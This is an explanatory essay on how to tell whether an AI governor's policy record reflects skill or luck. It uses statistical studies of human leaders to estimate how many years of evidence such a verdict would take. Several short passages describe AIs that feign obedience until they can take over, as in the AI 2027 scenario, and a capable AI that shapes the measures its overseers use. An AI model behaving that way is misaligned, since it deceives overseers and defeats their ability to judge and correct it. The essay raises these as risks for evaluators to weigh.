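# Attributing policy outcomes to an AI governor when judging its track record

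## What does it mean to credit an outcome to an AI governor?

An AI governor is an AI system with authority to make public policy decisions for a place or a policy area, either alone or subject to a human veto. Its track record is the decisions it made and the outcomes people observed while it held that authority. Crediting an outcome to the governor means claiming that the governor produced it and that it would not have happened anyway. No AI system has such authority today, although Albania has given one the title of minister. Most of what we know about attributing policy outcomes therefore comes from studies of human leaders.

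In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. Under this proposal, an AI should first make good decisions where little is at stake, such as in running a company. Before it takes over entirely, there should also be a period in which people make the weighty decisions mostly in consultation with it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic similarly wants people to expand the agency of AIs gradually as trust grows. It observes that trust in any person or system usually rests on direct checks, a track record, or both.

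In a staged handover, people give an AI wider authority step by step, and each step depends on how it did at the last, so someone has to grade its record. The closest thing to a working case is in the United Arab Emirates, where the cabinet plans to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out chains of actions without a person directing each one. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (2026), ministries will adopt it in phases, and wider rollout will be based on continuous assessment of performance and impact. The target still stood in late November, when Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* (2026) that 17 partners had joined.

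It is unclear how much governing the software will do. In April the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, promised "autonomous execution and decision-making". By August the official Huda Al Hashimi was saying "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). Either way, the plan for judging results looks weak. Ministers will answer for how fast they adopt the technology rather than for outcomes for the public, and Sheikh Mohammed expects the AI itself to help evaluate results. By contrast, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a formal model of how an organisation should adjust the authority it gives an AI, recommends basing trust mainly on evidence that outsiders have validated, and much less on the confidence the AI declares.

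### Trust and decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "handing over to AI". People hand off trust when they let an AI into a position where it could do them serious harm, and rely on it not to. They hand off decisions when the AI makes the decisions, officially or in practice. Kokotajlo compares a decision handoff to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier.

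People can trust someone without wanting them to make the decisions. A nonprofit board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or cling to office, and still not want to hire them because their attitude to risk differs from its own. Kokotajlo thinks it is harder to imagine letting an AI make all the important decisions without trusting it, since it could probably do great harm unless its monitors were extraordinarily good.

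One commenter on the essay found its terms imprecise. The commenter argued that a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, yet nobody describes the shareholders as having handed off trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how well the checks are designed. Kokotajlo conceded that the analogy was good and invited better terms. The complaint has less force against the idea of a decision handoff, which matters most for attribution because an evaluator has to estimate the effect of whoever determines the policy in practice. A veto that nobody uses does little to change who that is, unlike one that people use one time in five.

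### The half of the sum that nobody sees

Suppose a province puts an AI governor in charge of economic policy, and its economy grows by 4% a year over the next five years. Did the governor do well?

The governor effect is the actual outcome minus the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same place and period under a different governor. (For human leaders, this is called the leader effect.) The province's economy actually grew by 4% a year, subject to errors in the official statistics. If it would have grown by 3% under a different governor, the AI's effect is one percentage point a year, which makes the economy about 5% larger after five years. If it would have grown by 5%, the AI's effect is negative and the economy is about 5% smaller. But no other governor held office during those five years, so there is no record of the counterfactual growth rate.

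Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and usually cite Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) for it. A textbook section, *Problem of causal inference*, gives a medical example. Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new operation, she would have died after one. The operation would have shortened her life by three years, but her doctors can never know this because they see only what happened under the standard treatment. Medical researchers get around the problem by treating many patients, some one way and some the other, and comparing the average outcomes. The province went through those five years only once, so it offers no such comparison.

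Comparing an AI governor's results with those of the years before it arrived can credit it with changes it didn't cause. Suppose the province grew by 2% a year under the last government and 4% a year under the AI. The AI appears to have added two points. But export prices recovered during its term, and if the last government had stayed, the same recovery might have raised growth to 3%. In that case, half of the apparent gain would have nothing to do with the AI.

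Outcomes are also harder to attribute when the governor is much more capable than the people judging it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. People need not follow the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record, which for Rost means comparing outcomes with "a credible counterfactual". Rost thinks this is feasible when the gap in ability is moderate. For example, central banks change the economy they are judged on, but legislators with staff economists still evaluate them. A vastly more capable AI may change the causes at work so much that nobody can reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and it may also foresee and shape the measures its overseers use.

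Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, is more hopeful about borrowing from administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislatures that oversee them and may drift from their purpose. Administrative law offers rules for when to delegate and how to monitor those agencies, but it does not supply the missing growth figure. That figure is missing even when the governor is honest and no smarter than its overseers.

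### Compared with whom?

The definition doesn't specify which "different governor" to compare against. In the statistician Donald Rubin's framework, as van der Ster explains in *Causal inference*, the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. So the province has a separate governor effect for each alternative. Here are four, with invented figures.

| Who would have governed instead | Growth they would have delivered | Governor effect |
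|---|---|---|
| The previous government | 3% | +1 point |
| A typical human government | 4% | none |
| A human government advised by the same AI | 4.5% | −0.5 points |
| Another AI | 5% | −1 point |

The AI's conduct is the same in every row. Its supporters can truthfully report that it did better than the government it replaced, and its critics that the province would have done better to keep a human in charge and let the AI advise.

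*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random selection of cases, the judge received a scoring formula's recommendation on whether to demand cash bail. The study compared the judge alone, the judge with the formula, and the formula alone. The recommendations made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. The formula alone did worse than the judge, with or without help, at predicting who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime. The formula was a simple points score, and a further comparison used a language model that is now long out of date, so the results are no guide to present systems.

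It can be easier to tell whether one decision-maker is better than another than to tell how good either is. In a study of bail decisions, researchers compared a judge deciding alone with the same judge advised by a formula. When the judge demanded cash bail, nobody could see how that person would have behaved if released without it, so the researchers could not work out the judge's true error rate. They could still work out the difference in error rates between the judge alone and the judge with advice, because the cases that got the advice were chosen at random. They could calculate only upper and lower limits for the formula alone, because it had decided no cases.

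Which row of the table matters depends on the decision. Voters who want to know whether the change of government was a mistake need to compare the AI with the previous government, and officials choosing between suppliers need to compare it with the other AI. For a staged handover, the human government with AI advice seems the most important comparison and the easiest to forget. People can take an AI's advice without giving it authority. If an advised human would have done as well, the case for handing over authority needs another reason, such as speed. The consultation period that Bentham's Bulldog recommends would at least produce some evidence of how well advised humans do, though from different years than the AI's time in government.

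### What gets in the way

Evaluators cannot observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, and several things make the estimate poor. The most ordinary is noise, which is variation that the governor did not cause and that differs by place and year, such as a failed harvest or a factory closing because its owner died. Common shocks, such as a pandemic or a technology boom, affect many places at once. An AI governor would quite likely take office during a technology boom, since the advances that made it fit to govern would also be raising growth elsewhere.

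Policies can also take years to have an effect. A school reform may take twenty years to affect wages, so some of what happens in an AI governor's first term results from its predecessors' decisions. The governor also often shares decisions with a legislature, civil servants and whoever holds the veto, and growth figures don't show whose idea worked. Rare events may not occur at all during the period being judged. If a governor's policies carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there is still about a 95% chance that five years will pass without one.

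The standard deviation puts a number on the year-to-year noise in a province's growth by measuring how widely results scatter around their average. If growth averages 4% a year with a standard deviation of three percentage points, about two years in three will land between 1% and 7%, so a year at either end of that range is unremarkable.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the exercise were repeated many times. Here, the true value is the growth the province would average over a very long run under this governor in similar conditions. Five years that average 4%, with that much scatter, give an interval from about 1.4% to 6.6%, assuming that one year's luck does not carry over into the next. All four alternatives in the table fall inside it, so an evaluator could not confidently rank the AI above or below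 any of them on this evidence alone.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose the governor adds one percentage point to growth each year. Even if evaluators knew that growth would otherwise have been exactly 3%, five years of data would give them only about a 12% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold. A finding of "no significant effect" would therefore be very weak evidence that the governor made no difference. More years of data would raise the power, but slowly.

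### Cause, skill and the next job

People who consult a track record tend to want to know whether the AI caused the result, whether it is skilled, and whether it will do as well with more authority. A favorable answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a favorable answer to the others.

If the governor borrowed heavily to build a copper port and the price of copper then doubled, the governor would have caused the growth that followed, since a more cautious government would not have built the port. The governor effect would be positive. But if nothing known at the time pointed to a rise in the price, the decision was a gamble, and a fall in the price would have left the province with the debt and an idle port. Skill is a tendency to choose well across the range of things that might have happened, and only one of them happened. Skill can also go unrewarded, since a governor that spends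 sensibly on flood defences will show slightly lower growth over five years without a flood than one that spent nothing.

An AI that manages a province's economy skilfully may not be ready to run its police, or to govern a country whose decisions move world prices. Anthropic ties the extension of autonomy to the type of situation and the level of risk, which implies that a good record in one area earns authority mostly in that area. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on what might follow once AIs are in charge, describes a case in which the AIs hand power back because they cannot go further without entering unfamiliar conditions, and cannot make themselves trustworthy there.

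More authority can also change what an AI stands to gain by behaving badly, so Kokotajlo's distinction applies here too. A governor that a provincial council can dismiss has good reason to govern well whatever its aims are. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional scenario Kokotajlo uses for illustration, AIs appear obedient for months after they become able to take over, because appearing obedient is part of their plan. The story isn't evidence that any system would do this, but it describes a kind of AI whose record would look excellent until the last stage of the handover. Bentham's Bulldog accordingly treats evidence against scheming as a separate requirement from testing. Such evidence could come from consistently good behaviour in important situations where the AI had a real chance to misbehave, or from interpretability research, which directly studies what goes on inside a model.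 Growth figures from a province that could dismiss its governor at any time don't provide either kind of evidence.

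## What do the records of human leaders reveal about their skill?

Comparing growth before and after a change of leader is a poor way to measure how leaders affect growth, partly because the economy influences when leaders leave. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing fast.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got round this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths have little to do with the state of the economy, so the timing of the change in leader is effectively random. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

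### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken listed 1,108 national leaders who held power in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because an assassin may be reacting to conditions in the country. They also excluded 20 deaths that came too soon after another leader's death or for which they lacked growth data. This left 57 deaths.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether growth changed more around these deaths than at other times in the same countries. They counted changes in both directions, since growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one does. Income per person in China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after he died. In Mozambique, it fell by 7.7% a year under Samora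 Machel and rose by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. In many other countries, growth barely changed after the leader's death.

To estimate how much leaders differ, Jones and Olken compared variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). Suppose a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of σ. A five-year average then has a variance of σ²/5, and the change from one five-year average to the next has a variance of 2σ²/5, even if all leaders are identical. If leaders do differ, and their effects on growth have a standard deviation of θ, swapping one for another adds 2θ². Dividing the total by the part that comes from noise gives a ratio, J:

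J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

If leaders made no difference, J would be 1. Jones and Olken got 1.31, so growth changed more around the deaths than it normally does. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, which makes θ about 1.5 points. A leader who is one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 points to growth each year, enough to make the economy about 16% larger after a decade than under an average leader. This calculation assumes that a new leader's skill is unrelated to the predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble the people they replace, the changes in growth around deaths understate the variation among leaders, and the true spread is wider.

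The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, luck alone would produce changes this large about 2% of the time on one of Jones and Olken's two tests and about 6% of the time on the other. When they also skipped the first two years after each death, in case the death itself had disrupted the economy, those figures rose to 17% and 7%. As a check, they moved each death five or six years earlier and found nothing unusual.

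### Autocrats and democrats

Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies. In the 29 cases where an autocrat died, a difference of one standard deviation between leaders changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. In the 22 cases where a democratic leader died, J was 1.00, the value expected if leaders made no difference. The effect was especially clear among nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. This fits the common view that parties, legislatures and courts limit how much good or harm a leader can do.

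But the contrast reversed when other researchers used newer data. Jones and Olken had taken their growth figures from version 6.1 of the Penn World Table, a database that converts countries' economic output into comparable units. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, report that when Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2013) used version 6.2 in *Is newer better?*, democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not. The two versions rest on very similar raw data and almost identical methods. In an earlier account of the same project, Larson, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2009) saw no way to determine which version was best, so researchers can't simply prefer the newer one. Revisions affect annual figures and small countries most.

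Later work weakly supports the original finding. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) used version 9 of the same database and estimated that leader effects have a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies. That gap could easily be due to chance. Autocrats probably do vary more, but 29 and 22 deaths are too few to be sure.

If constraints dampen leader effects, an AI governor working under an active veto would affect growth less than one ruling alone. The cautious early stages of a handover would then be the least informative.

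Growth figures can be manipulated as well as noisy. Easterly and Pennings cite research that used the brightness of countries at night as an independent check on official output and found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. An AI governor that helped compile the statistics on its own performance would raise the same doubt.

### Shuffling the terms

Leaders rarely die in office, and it would be very hard to find out how every past mayor of a mid-sized city died. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) introduces a test that needs only the dates of each leader's term.

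Many earlier studies calculated the average result under each leader and then the share of the overall variation that those averages accounted for. This share, called R², runs from 0 to 1, and it can be high even when leaders have no effect on outcomes. Averages over a few years are noisy, and good years tend to come in runs, so whoever is in office during a good run gets the credit.

Berry and Fowler's solution is to find out how high R² would be if the terms had nothing to do with the results:

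1. Calculate R² using the leaders' real terms.
2. Within each place, put the terms in a random order, keeping the length of each one the same.
3. Calculate R² again using the shuffled terms.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often the shuffled terms fit better than the real ones.

Suppose a city grows by 1%, 1%, 4%, 4% and 4% over five years. Mayor A serves for the first two years and Mayor B for the last three. Their real terms fit the growth rates perfectly, with an R² of 1. If we reverse the order of the mayors, B gets the first three years, which average 2%, and A gets the last two, which average 4%. R² drops to 0.44.

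The real terms fit better, which hints that the mayors made a difference. But the false terms, which nobody served, still "explain" 44% of the variation. With only two mayors, there are only two possible orders, so the real one would fit better half the time by chance. The test becomes useful when it combines many places and many terms.

Berry and Fowler compared mayors' real terms with shuffled ones to see how much of the variation in employment each explained, using 70 of the 100 largest American cities. The real terms explained 61% of the variation, and the shuffled terms "explained" the same share on average. A researcher who had calculated only the figure for the real terms might have concluded that mayors largely determine how many people in their cities have jobs.

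### Who makes a detectable difference

The same test gave very different results for different kinds of leader. In the table, "borderline" means luck alone would produce the result between 5% and 10% of the time.

| Leaders | Evidence of leader effects | Little or no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Growth across all countries; borderline in lasting autocracies | Growth in lasting democracies |
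| US state governors | State revenue, federal aid, property crime; borderline for spending and violent crime | Income, employment |
| Mayors of large US cities | None | Income, employment, size and pay of the city workforce, property and violent crime |
| Heads of large US companies | Cash holdings | Eight other measures, including investment and return on assets |
| Sports coaches | Wins and winning margins in all six competitions studied | Penalties committed by opponents in American football |

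For national leaders, only 3 of 1,000 shuffles of their terms fitted the growth figures better than the real terms did. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost the same as Jones and Olken's figure. The agreement is reassuring because Berry and Fowler used a different method and a different source of growth data, going back to 1876.

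They also describe the effect as 24% of the variation in growth, but that figure compares standard deviations. The spread among leaders is 1.5 points, about a quarter of the 6-point standard deviation in annual growth. Squaring both shows that differences between leaders account for only about 6% of the variance.

The results for governors make sense if a governor controls the state's budget but not its economy. They hardly changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans, so party doesn't explain them. The results for federal aid and property crime call for caution, because they only just pass the usual significance threshold and are two of seven outcomes tested for governors. The result for revenue passes easily, but it shows only that governors made different choices about tax, not that some chose better.

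Mayors had no detectable effect on crime, which is more surprising because they appoint police chiefs. Berry and Fowler looked separately at cities where the mayor has more independent power, and again found no detectable effect. For company heads, they found an effect on one measure out of nine, which could well be luck with that many tests. This finding conflicts with much of the earlier research, which they think went wrong by ignoring how good years cluster.

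Coaches are the clearest case of leaders who affect outcomes, perhaps partly because they are easier to study. Everyone agrees that a coach is supposed to win, a season contains many games, and researchers can adjust for home advantage and the strength of each opponent. A provincial government has several aims and no regular series of comparable contests, so an AI governor would probably be closer to the mayor's position than the coach's.

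### What a null result means

Leaders may matter even when the test finds no effect, because it may lack the statistical power to detect one. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, the test usually missed leader effects that made up 5% of the variation and detected most of those that made up 15%. The records of mayors were among the datasets that gave the test less power.

Another reason would apply even with unlimited data, because the test detects only differences among the leaders who held office. Suppose every city chose its mayor so carefully that all of them were equally excellent. Shuffling their terms would not change the fit, so the test would find nothing, even though replacing one of these mayors with a randomly chosen person might be a disaster. Berry and Fowler suggest that this may be why they found so little among company heads and democratic leaders. Jones and Olken's method has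 the same limitation, since it can't detect the effect of a leader who dies in office if the successor governs the same way.

AI governors would often be in this situation. If the same model governs a province for three terms, or if each new governor is a slightly updated version of the last, one term may differ little from the next. A shuffling test on those terms would show no leader effects, even if the AI were far better or far worse than the human government it replaced. Detecting that difference requires including years or places under human government in the comparison.

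### Places choose their leaders

Including both kinds of government creates another problem, because leaders aren't assigned to places at random. In *Mayoral Experience or Municipal Capacity?* (2026), Machacuay, Lincovil and Rojas examined whether mayors with more experience of public management were better at getting things built, using data from 1,642 districts in Peru between 2015 and 2022. They measured this by the share of its investment budget that each district spent, which averaged 68%.

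To check whether they were really measuring the mayors' effect, they tested whether mayoral experience predicted the size of a district's economy before the mayors took office, which the mayors couldn't have caused. Across districts, each extra year of average mayoral experience was associated with an economy that had already been about 8% larger. Districts that were doing well seem to have been better at attracting and electing experienced mayors. Anyone who simply compared districts would have credited the mayors with advantages they had inherited.

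Machacuay and colleagues then looked at changes within each district. Peru had banned mayors from serving two terms in a row, so every district got a new mayor in 2019, and some had more experience than their predecessors. The change in experience did not predict the earlier size of the economy, which suggests that this comparison avoids at least some of the problem. More experience still went with slightly better spending, by about a third of a percentage point of the investment budget for each additional year.

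The mayors may not have caused even this small association. Districts that gained experience in 2019 had been slightly less developed to begin with, and an unmeasured factor accounting for about 3% of the remaining variation would be enough to eliminate the association. Machacuay and colleagues therefore don't claim that experience caused the improvement.

The first places to appoint an AI governor won't be a random sample either. They will probably have good digital records, competent officials and money to spend, which would help them prosper under almost any government. If evaluators simply compare them with places that kept human governors, the AI will look better than it is. Comparing each place with its own past would remove the effect of constant advantages, but not of those that were growing at the time.

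### Which leaders were good?

The evidence so far concerns whether leaders differ as a group. A staged handover requires a verdict on one particular governor, which is much harder to reach. Jones and Olken could average out much of the noise by combining nearly 600 years of growth data from around the deaths of 57 leaders, but a single national leader typically serves for about six years.

Easterly and Pennings tried to grade leaders individually by adapting a method that economists use to estimate how much schoolteachers raise their pupils' test scores. They first tested different ways of grading on simulated data, in which they set the true effects themselves. The simulations used the terms that real leaders had served, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for leader effects, 1 point for lasting differences between countries and 5 points for yearly noise.

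In the simulations, giving every leader the same grade was more accurate than the most natural method, grading leaders by average growth in office. The typical error was 1.5 points with identical grades and 3.2 points with average growth. If one leader's average was a point higher than another's, the first leader's true effect was only 0.18 points higher on average.

Their own method does better. It removes the growth that was common to the region that year, subtracts part of the growth that the country had under its other leaders, and then shrinks what is left towards zero, more so for short terms and volatile economies. The next section explains how much to shrink it. The typical error was still 1.3 points, barely better than treating all leaders as equal, and the simulations left out many complications of real countries.

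Easterly and Pennings then applied the method to 646 real leaders who had served for at least three years between 1951 and 2014. For 602 of them, or 93%, they could not distinguish the leader's effect from zero. Of the other 44 leaders, 26 seemed to have been good for growth and 18 bad. The number was so low mostly because of noise. In a simulation where the yearly noise was 1 point instead of 5, about 40% of leaders had effects distinguishable from zero.

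Some of the 44 are familiar successes and failures. Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence until he died in 1980, had the largest positive effect, and Idi Amin of Uganda had one of the most negative. But many famous leaders are missing, including Deng Xiaoping, whom people often credit with China's boom. He doesn't stand out because Chinese growth was volatile and also high under most of the country's other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are both on the negative list, partly because Europe grew so quickly while they were in office. Only 15 of the 44 were among the 25 best or 25 worst leaders by average growth.

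A leader's place on the list doesn't necessarily reflect skill. Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, has the most negative effect. Other countries responded to the coup with trade sanctions, and the economy collapsed. Cédras arguably caused the collapse, but it is poor evidence of how well he managed an economy. The list also gives all the credit to whoever was at the top. Emílio Médici ranks eighth as president during Brazil's boom, which many people attribute to his finance minister, Delfim Netto.

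The list also depends on choices that reasonable researchers could make differently. Different growth data often change who is on it. Comparing leaders with a fixed standard of about 2% growth, instead of with their own region, raises the share who stand out only from 6.8% to 7.7%, but shifts the list towards European and Asian leaders with positive effects. So the number of leaders who stand out is fairly stable, but their identities change, which is a problem for someone who has to decide about one particular governor.

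*Leader value added*, the published version (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), calculates the uncertainty differently, using an interval that doesn't require leader effects to follow a bell curve. The count of 44 comes from the 2020 calculation and may not hold exactly, but the conclusion is the same. Relatively few leaders stand out, many of those who do are surprises, and average growth in office is "mostly useless" for measuring a leader's contribution. The 2025 version slightly weakens one claim, finding autocrats "not much more likely" to stand out than democrats, where the 2020 version found them no more likely.

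Berry and Fowler acknowledge the same limitation in their test, which can show that leaders matter for some outcome but can't identify the good ones. Their example is coaches in America's National Football League (NFL), where leader effects are clear and the records are excellent. Adjusted for opponents, Adam Walsh's 1945 season was the best first season of any coach in the league's history. His next season was mediocre, and he never coached professionally again. Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good, and in 62% of them at least one coach had a first season as good as Walsh's.

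The simulations are a fair comparison because they measure how often at least one coach would do as well as Walsh by luck. The chance that Walsh himself would do so is much smaller, but we are only discussing him because he came first out of hundreds.

With up to four seasons of results, Berry and Fowler could not show that any coach in the league's history was better than average. Paul Brown was the first to pass the test, after five seasons. Bill Belichick's 17 seasons with the New England Patriots are much stronger evidence, since only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a coach with as good a record over that many seasons. Politicians rarely serve for 17 years, and Berry and Fowler think it will usually be difficult to tell whether an elected leader's success in a single four-year term came from talent or luck.

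## How many years would it take to tell skill from luck?

The number of years an evaluator needs depends mostly on how much governors differ in their effects and how much results vary from year to year for other reasons. If governors differ a lot and results are otherwise steady, a few years are enough. Economic growth requires a much longer record, because national leaders differ in their effects by about a percentage point a year and the noise is several times larger.

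### How much of a good record to believe

Suppose an evaluator takes a province's average growth under its AI governor and subtracts the growth a typical governor would have delivered. The difference is the governor's effect plus the average noise over the years in office. Let s be the standard deviation of true effects across governors, e the standard deviation of the noise in a single year, and T the number of years in office.

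1. Across many governors, the true effects have a variance of s².
2. The noise in one year has a variance of e². Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the average noise over T years has a variance of only e²/T, provided that each year's luck is independent of the last.
3. If luck is also unrelated to skill, the variances add up. The averages that evaluators observe therefore have a variance of s² + e²/T.
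4. Reliability is the share of this total that comes from the governors themselves:

reliability = s² / (s² + e²/T)

To estimate the governor's effect, an evaluator should multiply the observed difference by this share, the reliability. If the reliability is 0.3 and the province grew two points a year faster than expected, the best estimate of the governor's effect is 0.6 points a year.

In their 2017 draft, Easterly and Pennings illustrate the formula with s = 1 point and noise of 3.5 points for democracies, 5.5 for all countries together and 6 for autocracies. Reliability reaches one half when e²/T equals s², which takes e²/s² years.

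| Yearly noise (e) | Reliability after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years to reach one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 12 |
| 5.5 points | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 30 |
| 6 points | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 36 |

A reliability of 0.29 is low, but a record this noisy still provides some information about skill. If governor effects and noise both follow a bell curve, a governor who beats expectations by two points a year for five years in a typical democracy has about a 75% chance of being better than average. If two governors each serve five years in similar places, the more skilled one will have the better record about 68% of the time. With the noise of a typical autocracy, that falls to 61%, compared with 50% by chance.

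The waiting times are much less certain than they look in the table, because they depend on the square of s, which nobody knows precisely. Easterly and Pennings estimated both inputs for all leaders from two versions of the Penn World Table. Version 7.1 gives a spread of 0.89 points and noise of 5.5, so reliability takes 38 years to reach one half. Version 9 gives 1.42 and 4.7, so it takes 11 years. Another standard method put the spread for autocrats at roughly zero. If it were exactly zero, no record would be long enough, but Easterly and Pennings interpret the estimate as "small" rather than literally zero.

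The figure of 3.5 points for democracies also includes regional booms and slumps, which evaluators can partly remove by comparing a country with its neighbours. Easterly and Pennings made this adjustment in their 2020 version and estimated noise of 2.6 points and a spread of 1.04 in established democracies, which shortens the wait to about six years. Their figures for autocracies imply about 14 years. The evidence therefore supports an answer between six years and four decades, and most of that range is longer than a politician's term.

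### How long before a test would notice

An evaluator who wants more than a best guess can use a common research standard, which accepts a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, d. Assume for now that the evaluator knows exactly how much the province would have grown without the AI governor.

The average of T years has a standard error of e/√T, which is the typical distance between the average and the truth. To pass a test at the 5% level, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors away from the baseline. For 80% of possible results to clear that bar, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true effect therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors in total. Squaring both sides and rearranging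 gives:

T = 7.84e²/d²

| True governor effect (d) | Noise of 2.6 points | Noise of 3.5 points | Noise of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 53 years | 96 years | 282 years |
| 2 points a year | 13 years | 24 years | 71 years |
| 5 points a year | 2 years | 4 years | 11 years |

Doubling the effect cuts the wait to a quarter. The shortest waits in the table are slightly underestimated, because the formula assumes that evaluators already know how noisy growth is. If they had to estimate the noise from the governor's own record, detecting a five-point effect with noise of 3.5 points would take about six years instead of four.

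For a one-point effect in a typical democracy, reliability reaches one half after 12 years, but detection takes 96 years, by which time reliability would be 0.89. If evaluators ran the test after 12 years, they would have only a 17% chance of detecting the effect. The answers differ because reliability is about the best guess, which can be useful even if it is often wrong, and which draws on what we already know about how much governors vary. In the test, evaluators presume that the governor made no difference unless luck would rarely produce such a record.

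Firstlinks, an investment site, gives the example of a fund manager whose return above the benchmark in one year equals its usual yearly variation. A manager without skill has a 17% chance of doing this well, but Firstlinks mistakenly describes the 17% as the chance that the result is "just a random outcome generated by a manager with no skill". Suppose that only 5 managers in 100 are skilled, and half of the skilled ones do this well in a given year. Two or three skilled managers and about 16 unskilled ones will then have such a year, so most managers with this record will have no skill.

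The standard an evaluator should use depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. Officials choosing between two AI systems for a one-year contract might reasonably pick the one with the better record, since a 68% chance of choosing correctly is better than a coin toss and they can change their minds next year. It would be reckless to rely on the same evidence when giving an AI powers that people could never take back.

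### Luck that doesn't average out

Luck can persist from year to year, which neither formula accounts for. A banking crisis can depress growth for years, and an oil discovery can raise it for a whole term. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, reliability in a typical democracy takes about 35 years, instead of 12, to reach one half. Shocks that last for the whole term don't average out at all. If these vary by one point between places, as much as the governors do, reliability can't rise above one half, however long the governor serves.

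Easterly and Pennings attribute such lasting shocks to the leader, and say they designed their model to be generous to leaders. In earlier drafts, they tried to allow for luck that carries over, but had trouble distinguishing it from permanent differences between countries. The true spread among leaders may therefore be smaller than they estimate, and it may take more years to tell skill from luck.

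Bad luck also tends to come in bursts. To imitate real growth figures in their 2017 simulations, Easterly and Pennings drew about 85% of years from a fairly calm distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the other 15% from a volatile one, with a standard deviation of 11. On those figures, more than half of all five-year terms would include at least one volatile year. Two equally able governors could easily have very different records because one was in office during a war. Investors have a similar problem with funds that make steady gains and occasional large losses. *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, by Bailey and López de Prado, shows that how long a record has to be to demonstrate investment skill depends on the shape of the returns as well as their average and spread.

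### An uncertain baseline

The detection formula also treats the baseline as known, but evaluators have to estimate it, and luck affects that estimate too. If they estimate it from an equally long period under earlier governments, the AI must govern for twice as long before they can detect an effect of a given size. Detecting a two-point effect in a typical democracy would take 48 years under the AI governor, plus 48 years of earlier records. If only 20 years of earlier records are usable, then however long the AI governed, evaluators could never reliably detect an effect smaller than about 2.2 points.

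A longer term in office can even make the comparison harder. Lee Kuan Yew led Singapore for about 30 years of the period that Easterly and Pennings studied. Growth was strong under his successor, Goh Chok Tong, but lower than under Lee. Lee may have been a great leader and Goh a good one in a country with modest prospects, or Singapore may have been bound to grow quickly, in which case Lee was ordinary and Goh was poor. We can't tell which from the growth figures alone. Paul Biya in Cameroon and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe account for about two-thirds of their countries' data, so subtracting the national average would remove most of whatever they contributed.

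The same problem would be worse if an AI governor stayed in office for 40 years. Its record would be long enough to average out much of the noise, but the most recent human government to compare it with would have ended 40 years earlier.

### A governor that keeps changing

A long record is also useful only if skill stays the same. The lecture notes *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, which apply the same model of skill plus luck to investment funds, call constant skill "the key to measuring it". This is a tolerable assumption for a president, because people change slowly. But a developer can replace an AI governor with a new version overnight, and the new version may be better at some parts of the job and worse at others.

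Suppose an AI governor serves for five years in a typical democracy and beats expectations by two points a year. Its developer then replaces it with a new version whose skill correlates with the old version's at 0.5. The best estimate of the old version's skill is about 0.6 points a year, and the best estimate of the new version's is half that. If the developer releases a new version every year, evaluators might have to base their verdict on a series of one-year records, each from a slightly different governor.

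They could insist on keeping the same version throughout the trial, but after 12 years they would have a moderately reliable verdict on a system that was long out of date. Some research on schoolteachers handles gradual changes in skill by giving recent results more weight. That would probably help with small updates, but the estimate would be noisier because it would rely on fewer years.

### Checking every year until it looks good

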